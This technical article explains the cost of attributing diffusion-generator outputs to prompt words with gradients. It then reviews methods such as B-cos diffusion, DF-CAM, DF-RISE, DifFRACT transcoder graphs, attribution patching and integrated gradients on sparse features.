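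The full Jacobian is impractical to compute. A backward pass through a network takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the program usually repeats the forward pass first to save memory, so each row of the Jacobian takes about as long as three generations. At two seconds per generation, the 786,432 rows for a 512 by 512 colour picture would take 55 days. Computing the Jacobian for the latent, before the decoder, would reduce this to 16,384 rows and 27 hours. The full Jacobian would also be too large for anyone to read. Stable Diffusion 2.0 represents a prompt by 77 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, so the Jacobian for the picture would have 62 billion entries.

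### One region or one word

Let $x$ be the picture, $c$ the prompt embeddings and $J = dx/dc$ the Jacobian of the whole sampling chain. Suppose the output is a score for one region, $F = w^{\top}x$, where the weights $w$ are zero outside the region. Then

$$\nabla_c F = J^{\top} w$$

This is a weighted sum of the rows of $J$, so one backward pass computes it and gives the scores of all the words. A CLIP rating works the same way, with $w = \partial F/\partial x$. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses this shortcut to attribute the outputs of language models. Computing the full Jacobian there takes one backward pass for each number in the model's final hidden state, while attributing a single property, such as the model's confidence, takes only one.

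A word's heatmap has one direction in the input and all the pixels in the output. Let $\delta_i$ be the displacement of word $i$, which is $c_i - \varnothing_i$ at that word's position and zero everywhere else. Moving the prompt by a small fraction $h$ of this displacement gives

$$x(c + h\,\delta_i) \approx x(c) + h\,J\delta_i$$

$J\delta_i$ is a Jacobian-vector product, a weighted sum of the columns of $J$ with one entry for each pixel value. The integral that divides guidance among the tokens averages products of this kind. Forward-mode differentiation computes each product in one pass, whereas backward passes would need one pass per pixel value because each pass produces a row of $J$.

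Forward mode computes a rate of change alongside every ordinary value. Write $\dot x_t$ for the rate at which the noisy image changes as the prompt moves along $\delta_i$. The starting noise does not depend on the prompt, so $\dot x_T = 0$, and each sampler step $\Phi_t$ updates the rate by

$$\dot x_{t-1} = \frac{\partial \Phi_t}{\partial x_t}\,\dot x_t + \frac{\partial \Phi_t}{\partial c}\,\delta_i$$

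At the end, $\dot x_0 = J\delta_i$. In the earlier two-step example, with $x_1 = x_2 + 2c$ and $x_0 = 3x_1 - c$, the rates for $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_0$ are 0, 2 and $3\times 2 - 1 = 5$. The last rate is the total effect of $c$. The program applies each layer's derivative to the rate as the layer runs, so it never writes out the matrices.

Forward mode has no backward pass, so the program can discard each value and its rate of change once the operations that use them have finished (*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026). *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025) puts both time and memory at about twice those of an ordinary run, and *Solving continuum and rarefied flows using differentiable programming* (2025) also gives a factor of roughly two for computation. Current software can do this at scale. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) computed Jacobian-vector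 products in PyTorch while training text-to-image models, using an attention routine that supports forward mode. Such routines can be slower than the ones generators normally use, so a fair estimate is that each product takes as long as two to three ordinary generations.

Where the software does not support forward mode, two ordinary generations with the same seed give an approximation:

$$J\delta_i \approx \frac{x(c + h\,\delta_i) - x(c - h\,\delta_i)}{2h}$$

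Mahajan and colleagues computed their row sums this way, but for a single denoiser step and with the noisy image as the input. They shifted every value in one latent channel by $+h$ and by $-h$, then compared the two noise predictions. Stable Diffusion's latent has four channels, so a map takes eight denoiser calls. These can run as one batch and need no backward pass.

The difficulty is choosing $h$. If it is too large, the two generations can end up on opposite sides of a jump and show different pictures. If it is too small, rounding error dominates the difference between them. For example, if a pixel value just above 0.5 changes by 0.002 between the two runs, rounding the two values in 16-bit arithmetic can put that difference off by about a quarter.

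### The bill for one picture

With 30 steps and guidance, one generation takes 60 denoiser calls, two per step. Both calls depend on $x_t$, so the derivative includes both. To compute the gradient of one region's score, the program generates the picture (60 calls), repeats those calls to recover the intermediate values it did not store (60), and runs backwards through them (equivalent to 120). The total is equivalent to 240 calls, or four generations. Integrated gradients with 50 path points therefore takes as much compute as 200 generations.

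| Result | Method | Cost in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of every pixel | One backward pass per pixel | 2.4 million |
| Plain gradient of one region's score, all words | One backward pass | 4 |
| Plain derivative of all pixels, one word | Forward mode | 2 to 3 |
| IG for one region's score, all words | 50 backward passes | 200 |
| IG heatmap for one word | 50 forward-mode passes | 100 to 150 |
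| Effect of removing one word | Leave-one-out | 1, plus the original picture |

These figures leave out the text encoder, the decoder and any scoring network, and they assume that a backward pass takes exactly as much compute as two forward passes. At two seconds per generation, the region's IG scores take almost seven minutes and the word's heatmap takes three to five. Computing these gradients is therefore possible, despite the 2022 objection. The objection still has some force because attention weights are more convenient to get, since the original generation produces them with almost no extra compute.

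Several heatmaps can share part of the computation, because the ordinary values are the same for every word and only the rates differ. For the four words of "monkey with hat walking", one ordinary run and four sets of rates take about as much compute as five generations per path point, or 250 in total, compared with 400 for four separate calculations. The heatmap of the whole prompt needs no derivatives. By completeness, the maps of all the tokens add up to the picture with the prompt minus the picture with the null prompt, so the whole-prompt heatmap takes only two generations.

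The weakest assumption is that 50 path points are enough. In the world with two images, a sum along a path between two starting noises needed about 2,200 points to bring its error within 5%. If a path between prompts has a similar jump, computing one region's scores would take as long as 8,800 generations, or nearly five hours.

Leave-one-out takes far less compute for a short prompt, and each removal shows how every pixel changes. Gradients take less when there are many inputs. Changing each of the 16,384 numbers in the starting latent separately would take 16,384 generations, but one IG calculation scores them all with the compute of 200 generations. Attribution at a single step also takes little compute. The noisy image stays fixed, so only the denoiser call with the prompt matters, and scoring a region with 50 path points takes the compute of about 150 denoiser calls, or two and a half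 generations.

### Where the memory goes

A backward pass goes through the network's layers in reverse, and at most layers it uses activations, the values computed during the forward pass. A simple implementation stores the activations for every layer at every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps.

The best measurements come from reward fine-tuning, which trains the generator to raise the score that a second network gives its images. This requires differentiating the score with respect to the generator's weights. These gradients are used for training, not for explaining images, but they pass through the same sampling chain, and computing them has the same memory problem.

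Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion uses about 20 GB of memory for one image, so a chain of 50 denoising steps would need about 1 TB. Their method, AlignProp, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer, which halves the memory. Attribution trains no weights, so it should need no more than this reduced amount.

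Checkpointing then brought the figure from 512 GB down to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that stores only the latent that enters each step. Working backwards from the last step, the program loads each step's latent, runs the denoiser again while keeping the activations, computes the derivative and discards the activations. Thirty latents in 16-bit numbers take up about 1 MB. The gradient is the same as before apart from rounding, but computing it takes longer. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that checkpointing doubled the processing per training step. The simple count predicts a somewhat smaller increase, from three generations to four.

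Other methods reconstruct the intermediate images instead of storing them. Adjoint methods treat the sampling chain as a differential equation and solve a second equation backwards in time for the gradient. Reversible methods change the sampler so that every step has an exact inverse. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, timed one of each on an A100 GPU, along with a faster approximation of their own. The task was one gradient with respect to the noisy latent:

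| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| AdjointDPM (adjoint) | 17.1 s | 15.9 GB |
| DOODL (reversible) | 27.2 s | 18.6 GB |
| Gradient shortcut | 1.9 s | 10.3 GB |

The shortcut runs the whole chain forwards but only one step backwards, so a generation on this system takes a little under 1.9 seconds. AdjointDPM's gradient therefore takes about as long as nine generations, rather than four. At that rate, IG with 50 points would take as long as 450 generations, so the estimate of 200 is more a target for an efficient program than a figure to expect from any existing one.

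### Stopping after the last few steps

Many reward methods save time and memory by truncation: they backpropagate through only the last $K$ sampling steps and treat the image entering those steps as a constant. Clark and colleagues used 50 steps and got the most reward for their computing time with $K=1$. Gradients grew very large as $K$ increased, and on a reward for beauty the results got worse beyond $K=10$.

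Truncation does not always pay off so early. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) applies it to a video generator with 25 steps in training:

| $K$ | Video quality score | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

The untrained model scored 52.99. Most of the gain came with the second and third steps, and the last increase of 0.33 is close to the variation of 0.26 between repeated runs. The paper calls the truncated gradient biased and does not claim that it matches the full gradient. If memory kept growing at this rate, all 25 steps would take about 200 GB.

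*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports a similar levelling off for an image model with 50 steps. Extending the gradient beyond the last 10 to 15 steps did not improve rewards further, and truncation cut the time per training iteration from 83.8 seconds to between 39 and 57 seconds. The paper concludes that most of the useful signal is near the end of the chain.

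But that conclusion depends on the reward. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. They used most of their compute on the early steps, when the image is noisiest, and scored 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute of an earlier method. Their method does not differentiate the reward, so this is only indirect evidence about gradients, but it suggests that early steps matter most when the question is about content.

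Prabhudesai and colleagues found the same in their AlignProp experiments, where they switched off their trained matrices for ten steps at a time. The early steps mainly affected what the picture showed, and the late steps mainly affected its fine detail. A truncated attribution for "hat" would therefore mostly measure the word's effect on the details of a hat that was already there. It would also give the starting noise a score of exactly zero, although the noise determines much of the layout.

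Training tolerates this because all the steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues found that a model trained with $K=1$ also behaved differently at earlier steps, and that these changes contributed to the final pictures. Training only needs a gradient that points in a useful direction, but an attribution has to give the right size for each word's effect, and no later training round will correct its errors.

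The two-image world shows how much truncation can miss. From a start of 0, the prompt's total effect over five steps was 1,665. Truncated to the last $K$ steps, it is:

| $K$ | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 305 |
| 4 | 985 |
| 5 | 1,665 |

The two earliest steps account for 82% of the total. Real generators are less extreme than this example, which sits exactly on the boundary between two images. With IG, the completeness check would show that part of the effect is missing, but not which words lost credit.

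### Approximations that reach the early steps

Dou and colleagues' gradient shortcut does reach the early steps. The final image is the starting noise plus the changes from all the steps. To differentiate with respect to the starting noise, the shortcut treats every change after the first as a constant, so only the first step's derivative remains. For an input used at every step, such as the prompt, it either adds up its direct effects on each step or samples one step at random.

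The shortcut worked very well as an optimisation method. In one test, Dou and colleagues adjusted noisy latents so that a classifier would mislabel the finished pictures. The shortcut succeeded for 96% of 1,179 pictures, compared with about 52% each for AdjointDPM and DOODL, which differentiate through the entire chain. They think the shortcut helps because it avoids exploding gradients.

An attribution should include those large derivatives. In the two-image world, the shortcut gives a derivative of 0.625 for a start of 0, where the exact value is 850, and 0.60 for a start of 2, where the exact value is practically zero. It therefore makes the two starts look almost equally sensitive, although 0 is on the boundary between the two images and 2 is far from it. For the derivative with respect to the prompt at a start of 0, the shortcut gives 3 instead of 1,665. Dou and colleagues prove a bound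 on the error, but their proof assumes that the chain strongly shrinks differences, which is false near such a boundary.

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, keep some of the interaction between steps. They generate the picture normally, choose two points $k > j$ on the chain of a rectified-flow model, and replace the route with two straight leaps, from $x_k$ to $x_j$ and from $x_j$ to the final image. With the prompt in place of the weights, their gradient is

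$$\frac{dx_0}{dc} \approx -j\,\frac{\partial v(x_j)}{\partial c} - (k-j)\,\frac{\partial v(x_k)}{\partial c} + j(k-j)\,\frac{\partial v(x_j)}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial v(x_k)}{\partial c}$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity. The last term carries the earlier effect through the later step, and truncation and the shortcut both lose it. Memory stays constant because only two steps need activations. But Liang and colleagues shrink the last term to stabilise training, and an attribution would have to keep it at full size.

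The leaps can also land far from the real images. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, found that training becomes unstable when this error is large. They avoid the error by replaying the sampler's actual steps, with derivatives switched on for only a few of them. Their gradient still multiplies at most one Jacobian between steps, so it cannot reproduce the amplification over a long chain. Anyone using such a method for attribution would first have to compare its gradient with the full one on some pictures.

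### Models that need few steps

Some newer generators produce a picture in one to four steps. A four-step model without guidance makes 4 denoiser calls instead of 60. The number of generations in the first table stays the same, but each takes a fifteenth of the time if the denoiser is equally large. The 200 generations for one region's score then take about as long as 13 generations with 60 calls each. Leave-one-out speeds up by the same factor, so it keeps its advantage.

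Memory changes more. At AlignProp's figure of about 10 GB per step, four steps take about 40 GB, so one large GPU can differentiate the whole chain without checkpointing or truncation. Liang and colleagues warn that running an ordinary model for only four steps makes pictures noisy or blurry, so it can't replace a model designed for few steps. They also rate few-step models below multi-step ones in image quality and in how well they follow the prompt. The attribution also applies only to the few-step model's own picture, which can differ from the picture another model makes from the same prompt and seed.

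Using fewer steps does not necessarily make the gradient smoother. A one-step model that copied the five-step chain of the two-image world would still map a starting value of 0.003 to 0.99, so its slope at 0 would also be 850.

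## Which gradient methods have worked on denoising generators, and what did they find?

Attribution would be easy if a generator's output were a linear function of its input, because the gradient would be the same everywhere and gradient times input would equal integrated gradients (IG) from a zero baseline. Real generators are far from linear, so some researchers have built a generator that reduces to a linear map for each input, or linearised an existing one around a single prompt. Others leave the network unchanged but explain only one denoising step, or only the output of a second model that takes the denoiser's activations as input.

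### B-cos diffusion: a generator that reduces to a linear map

Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, rebuilt the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from B-cos units, which other researchers had developed for classifiers. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function. A B-cos unit has no bias and computes

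$$f(x) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^{\top}x$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 and $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$. If $B$ is greater than 1, the output is small unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the inputs, which makes them easier for people to interpret.

For a unit with $B=2$, $x=(3,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, the cosine between $x$ and $w$ is 0.6 and the output is $0.6\times 3=1.8$. With the cosine held constant, the unit multiplies $x$ by $(0.6, 0)$, so the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. The ordinary gradient also includes each input's effect on the cosine. Gradient times input then gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. The second score is negative because increasing the second input turns $x$ away from $w$.

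With all the cosines held constant, a stack of such units is a product of matrices, so for any given input the network reduces to $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. The network can still represent complicated functions because $W(x)$ changes with the input. In cross-attention, Bernold and colleagues make the value layer a B-cos layer and treat the attention weights as constants.

The reduction has to hold for the whole sampling chain, not just for one call of the denoiser. Drawing fresh noise at every step would add something to the image that no multiple of the prompt can account for, so Bernold and colleagues use a deterministic sampler, with $\sigma_t=0$. The starting noise and some sampler constants still come from outside the prompt, so $W(x)\,x$, where $x$ is the prompt, does not reproduce the image exactly.

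The denoiser receives the prompt as CLIP's raw word embeddings, with position information added. Unlike the text encoder's outputs, these embeddings contain no information from other words, so each score applies to one token alone. The researchers also mask the start and end markers and the padding, so only the prompt's tokens receive scores. However, the denoiser no longer gets the encoder's information about how the words relate to one another.

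Each pixel has six channels, $(r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b)$, because with the usual three a black pixel would be all zeros, and gradient times input would give it an attribution of zero. The network predicts the clean image directly and works on 64 by 64 pixel images without an autoencoder.

The score of token $i$ is its share of the total contribution, summed over all pixels $p$ and channels $k$:

$$S_i = \frac{\big|\sum_{p,k} (W_i x_i)_{p,k}\big|}{\sum_j \big|\sum_{p,k} (W_j x_j)_{p,k}\big|}$$

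The formula needs only the sum over the outputs, so one backward pass gives the scores of all tokens.

The score measures how much of the total output passes through the token. It does not measure brightness, as summing the values of an ordinary picture would, because the six channels of a pixel always add up to 3, whatever its colour. A word that makes a pixel redder by raising $r$ and lowering $1-r$ by the same amount contributes zero, because the two changes cancel. Colour words still receive sizeable scores on average, such as 12.4% for "green" and 9.3% for "red", so the cancellation is not complete.

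### What the B-cos scores showed

Bernold and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 captioned pictures, 20,000 each of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Training took about three days on one consumer graphics card.

To check how much of the calculation $W(x)$ captures, they rebuilt a picture from the prompt and $W(x)$ alone. For "a penguin with green hat", generated in four steps, the rebuilt picture was noticeably too dark. Since $r$ and $1-r$ must add up to 1, they corrected this by dividing each channel by the sum of its pair. The mean squared error was then 0.0045, which means a typical error of about 7% of the colour range. This is a good match, but it comes from one picture. The correction also removes any error that scales both channels of a pair by the same factor, while the token scores come from the uncorrected values.

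Averaged over the training captions, words for things scored much higher than function words:

| Token | Average score |
|---|---|
| muffins | 30.1% |
| flamingo | 27.8% |
| banana | 20.6% |
| penguin | 17.1% |
| cat | 15.6% |
| to | 4.21% |
| a | 3.01% |
| stock | 1.26% |

"Stock" usually describes a picture's licence rather than its content, so a low score makes sense. The ranking is plausible, but the scores could still be wrong for individual pictures. The scores for each prompt add up to 100%, so a word also tends to score higher in a short caption than in a long one.

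In the most useful result, a prompt asked for a shark, the picture contained none, and the word "shark" received a score of 0.18%. Bernold and colleagues suggest using such low scores to decide which pictures to regenerate. They do not report how often a low score means a missing object, and a high score does not guarantee that the object was drawn correctly. In one of their pictures, "flamingo" had a high score, but the model may have associated the word with the colour purple and drawn a purple cloud.

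The researchers also generated four pictures from the same seed with slightly different prompts. Replacing the high-scoring "flamingo" with "pizza" changed the picture completely, while replacing "small" with "big" changed only some colours. This agrees with the scores, but the researchers describe the link as unclear because small prompt changes can send the denoising chain in a different direction.

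The B-cos models generated worse pictures than an ordinary model trained on the same data. A B-cos variant that predicts noise and uses the full text encoder produced better-looking pictures but was harder to explain. Its rebuilt pictures resembled noise, and even after the researchers added the starting noise back, a penguin's orange beak and feet came out bright blue. The end marker contributed more than any word of the prompt, and the 70 padding tokens together made up about 45% of the total contribution. So some of the choices that made the explanation work also lowered picture quality. Because the B-cos model is a different network from Stable Diffusion, its scores explain only its own pictures.

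### DF-CAM and DF-RISE: heatmaps for one step

*Explaining generative diffusion models via visual analysis for interpretable decision-making process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) left the generator unchanged and made a separate heatmap for each denoising step. It used a latent diffusion model with 30 deterministic steps.

DF-CAM is a version of Grad-CAM that replaces the category score with the sum of all the values $R_t$ that the denoiser returns at step $t$. It differentiates this sum with respect to a stack of feature maps inside the denoiser. This takes one backward pass through one denoiser call, so it avoids the heavy computation and instability of differentiating through the full denoising chain. But $\sum R_t$ is hard to interpret because it adds up the noise predicted across the latent, and positive and negative values cancel.

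The sign is also a problem. In a classifier, ReLU keeps the positions that raise a category's score. With $x_t$ fixed, anything that raises the predicted noise lowers the predicted clean image. The same network would therefore give the complementary heatmap if its output were the clean image, and nothing about the picture favours either map.

The gradient output also doesn't show which word a region corresponds to. For "an astronaut riding a horse", Park and colleagues report that the heatmap moves from the astronaut to the horse between steps 2 and 4, and that it covers the saddle and reins when "riding" matters most. They supported this by comparing selected heatmaps with a relevance score for each word, which comes from another method. The match between a region and a word is therefore a judgement about those selected examples.

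DF-RISE uses no gradients. It sets random elements of the noisy latent to zero, runs the denoiser on the result, and measures how similar the output is to the normal output. The similarity measure compares structure and ignores brightness and contrast. If $M_n$ is the $n$-th mask, with 1 where it keeps an element, and $s_n$ is the similarity, the heatmap is

$$S = \sum_{n} s_n M_n$$

scaled to run from 0 to 1. An element scores high if the output stays similar whenever that element is present. In the examples, the heatmaps began at the heads of the horse and the astronaut and later spread over the whole picture. One difficulty is that setting noisy values to zero also removes noise, so the denoiser receives an image with less noise than its timestep indicates.

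To test the heatmaps, Park and colleagues deleted pixels from generated pictures, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the distance from the originals with FID. They also did the reverse, adding pixels back in order of importance. Each number below is the area under the resulting curve for 1,000 captions. LIME is an older method that scores segments of an image:

| Order of pixels | Deletion | Insertion |
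|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.655 | 0.641 |
| LIME | 0.595 | 0.693 |
| DF-RISE | 0.804 | 0.593 |
| DF-CAM | 0.701 | 0.553 |

The paper's column headings and caption give opposite rules for reading these results. Under the headings, higher deletion scores and lower insertion scores are better, which makes DF-RISE best at deletion and DF-CAM best at insertion. Under the caption, LIME would be best at both, and the two new methods would rank below random order. The headings fit the test better because FID is a distance, so deleting important pixels should raise it quickly and adding them back should lower it quickly.

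Even on that reading, the test shows only that the highlighted pixels matter to how the picture looks, not that the denoiser relied on those regions. The result also depends on the choice of masks. When the researchers replaced their masks with those of RISE, the classifier method that DF-RISE adapts, the deletion score fell to 0.655, no better than random order.

### DifFRACT: linearising Flux around one prompt

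*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) linearises an existing generator to study how one part of it affects another. The main model studied is FLUX.1[schnell], a version of Flux that needs only four steps and no guidance. In its first 19 blocks, as in Stable Diffusion 3, text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only in attention. Each attention layer is followed by MLPs, small networks that process every token separately. All of these layers add their outputs to a running total for each token, called the residual stream.

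Single neurons in an MLP are often hard to interpret, so researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder. This second network represents a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as red regions or the word "cat". But a sparse autoencoder describes activations at only one place in the network. A researcher who wants to know how an early feature affects a later one still has to account for the nonlinear MLPs between them.

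A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $z$ holds the activations of 49,152 features, most of which are kept at zero by a penalty during training. Mazur and colleagues also fed in the timestep, because the MLP's inputs change a lot between steps. They trained 32 transcoders, one for text and one for images in each of the first 16 blocks. On average, 23 to 605 features were active per token, depending on the block. The text transcoders left at most about 1% of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained, while the image transcoders left between 4% and 30% unexplained.

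For one prompt and one step, the researchers then make three changes to the network:

- The attention weights keep the values they had for this input.
- Each normalisation layer, which rescales a token's activations by their spread, keeps the divisor it had for this input.
- Each MLP gives way to its transcoder, plus the transcoder's error on this input as a constant.

On this input, the altered network gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. But every remaining operation is linear as long as the same features stay active.

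### Why gradient times input is exact here

Suppose we want to explain why a certain feature is active. Its preactivation $h$, the value just before ReLU, is now a constant plus a weighted sum of its sources:

$$h = b + \sum_k v_k z_k, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_k} = v_k$$

The gradient $v_k$ does not depend on $z_k$, so $z_k v_k$ is exactly the term source $k$ adds. With $h = 2 + 3z_1 - z_2$, $z_1=0.5$ and $z_2=1$, the contributions are 1.5 and −1, which sum to $h-b=0.5$, where $b=2$ is the constant term. IG from a baseline of zero would give the same scores, since the gradient is constant along the path.

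In the network, one backward pass from $h$ gives the gradient $g$ on the residual stream after each block. A feature adds its activation times a fixed vector $d_k$, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the MLP's output. A factor $\gamma$, which is constant within a step, scales that output before it joins the residual stream. The contribution is therefore

$$A_k = z_k\,(g\odot\gamma)^{\top} d_k$$

The same backward pass also gives the contributions of the transcoder errors and the network's inputs. It treats the MLP outputs as constants, so $A_k$ measures only a feature's direct contribution to $h$, not its effect through other features it activates. Repeating the calculation for each source gives a graph that shows the indirect paths.

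Freezing attention leaves out any influence a word has through the attention weights. For example, an image token might receive $p \times v = 4$ from the text, where $p=0.8$ is an attention weight and $v=5$ is what the attended word supplies. With $p$ frozen, the word that supplies $v$ gets all the credit for the 4, and another word that raised $p$ from 0.1 to 0.8 gets none. A graph built this way can therefore show what information passed from "hat" to the image, but not why the image attended to "hat".

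The contributions are also exact only for the network linearised at this one input. A large enough change in any feature switches other features on or off and alters the attention weights, so the contributions no longer predict the result.

### The cost and completeness of a graph

Each feature in the graph needs its own backward pass. Mazur and colleagues start from the target, expand the most influential sources first, and stop after 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU. The graph for an image feature starts with about 10,000 nodes, because every token position counts separately. They then add up each feature's contributions over positions and drop the weakest nodes, which leaves a median of 310 nodes, still a large graph for one feature at one position and one step.

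The contributions should add up to $h-b$, but the researchers discard very small ones. For image features, the median gap between the sum and $h-b$ was 6.5% before they dropped nodes and 10.9% after. More seriously, recognisable features made up only 46% of the total in image graphs, compared with 84% for text features. In the image graphs, transcoder errors and unexpanded sources made up 30%, and most of the rest came directly from the network's inputs or fell below the thresholds.

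To test the graphs against the original network, they took 30 influential features from each of 86 graphs, removed them from the network one at a time, and measured how much the other features changed. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of these effects averaged 0.68 for image graphs and 0.55 for text graphs, so the predictions are informative but far from exact. The test did not check whether the predicted signs were correct.

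### From prompt-driven to image-driven computation

Graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps show a large shift. The average shares of absolute attribution were:

| Step | From text tokens | From image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 94.6% |

These shares include connections between text features, so the 89.9% is not simply the part of an image feature that comes from the prompt. FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, shows almost the same change, with the image share rising from 22.1% to 93.9%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image share rises only from 8.5% to 63.9%, so the text has a direct effect for longer.

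The 5% figure for the last step covers only the prompt's direct effect at that step. The prompt's total effect on the finished picture is larger, because by then the noisy image already contains most of the prompt's contribution.

An intervention by Mazur and colleagues supports the timing. They multiplied the activations of the text features for "cat" by −30, which removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures (72.2%) when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two.

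### Changing features to test the graphs

In ten experiments, annotators compared each altered picture with the original from the same seed, without knowing which change the researchers had made. Five of the experiments had three annotators and the rest had one. Four of the comparisons were:

| Outcome | Features chosen with the graph | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball bat keeps its shape but is no longer recognisable as one | Context features: 87.5% | Features for the bat itself: 27.1% |
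| Dog turns into a cat | Dog features and a cat-suppressing feature: 36.1% | Dog features alone: 2.8% |
| Water stays intact, counting only pictures where the reflection faded or vanished | Earlier reflection feature: 86.4% (38 of 44) | Later reflection feature: 37.5% (18 of 48) |
| Red object moves to the right | "Right" raised and "left" lowered: 85% | "Left" lowered alone: 39% |

The context features in the baseball example respond to words such as "glove" and "batter", which do not appear in the prompt. A search for features that are active on "baseball bat" would miss them, but the graph shows that they contribute. The 87.5% result depends heavily on the rater. It fell to 37.5% when a vision-language model rated the same pictures, because the model still classified many of the plain sticks as bats.

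In the dog example, a text feature active on the word "dog" contributes negatively to a cat feature in the image. Inverting this text feature alone never produced a cat. Inverting it while also suppressing the dog features produced one in over a third of cases, but the researchers also used different strengths in the combined test, so the text feature may not explain the whole difference.

As a control in the reflection experiment, the researchers suppressed two features in the same block at the same strength. These features had about 1% of the main source's contribution, and suppressing them had no visible effect in any of 85 pictures, so their small attribution correctly predicted a small effect.

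The most careful comparison concerns objects with a typical colour. Asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws a red one. The graph of an image feature for red shows why: features on the words "stop sign" push it up more strongly than "white" pushes it down. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three others, and varied only how they chose the three. Each condition covers eight prompts with 30 seeds:

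| Choice of the three other features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features have a modest advantage over features that are often active together. The 5.4-point difference in colour is not statistically significant. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects, but this gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant when the vision-language model was the rater. The advantage was larger on the other two models, where only the vision-language model rated the pictures. In FLUX.1[dev], the graph's features corrected 81.9% of the pictures that had shown the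 typical colour, compared with 62.7% for features that are often active together. One prompt, for a blue strawberry, failed on all 30 seeds, perhaps because people and models recognise a strawberry partly by its red colour.

A graph can also show where a problem is without showing how to fix it. For "a room without a cat", the text features for emptiness were active, but amplifying them only raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from every picture.

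The examples behind all these numbers came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, not a random sample, so they may not be typical. Multiplying an activation by −30 or −80 also takes the network far outside the range where the linear contributions are exact. The interventions show that the graphs identify features that matter, but they are weak evidence that the contributions have the right size.

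### Attribution patching

Transcoders are expensive to train, and attribution patching manages without them. It approximates activation patching, an experiment that replaces one component's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from another run and measures how an output $m$ changes. That takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the change with a gradient:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a'-a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

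*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a gradient method to find the attention heads that drive a sparse-autoencoder feature in a model that reads images and text. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component. The researchers took the gradient in the normal run and again in a run with the image information averaged away. Both would give the same scores if the model were linear. The top heads were largely the same, which suggests that the estimate was good enough to rank them.

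The estimate fails where the output saturates, just as gradient times input does. The IG variant averages the gradient over several points between $a'$ and $a$. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses 10 points and a baseline of zero to score features in language models. Aswal and Hudelot compute scores of the same form for a diffusion language model, but for a whole layer at once.

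DifFRACT's contributions, like attribution patching's scores, have the form of activation times gradient. Unlike DifFRACT, attribution patching lets attention, normalisation and the MLPs vary, so its gradient includes effects on attention weights and indirect routes through later layers. However, attribution patching is only an approximation, and its scores do not show which route an effect took.

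### IG on sparse features of image generators

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used IG to find features behind gender, age and race biases in two image generators. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a feature vector $s$, and a small classifier uses $s$ to estimate the probability $F(s)$ that the picture shows, say, a woman. They applied IG to $F$ to score each feature, added up the scores over many generated pictures, and selected the features with the highest totals. Scaling these features or adding a constant to them during generation changed the balance of groups in the pictures while preserving image quality.

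This design avoids most of the difficulties with generators. The output is one number, and the input is a short list of active features. Because the classifier works from the features, the gradient need not pass through the rest of the sampling chain. For the same reason, a high score shows only that the classifier relies on a feature. Showing that the generator relies on it too requires changing the feature during generation.

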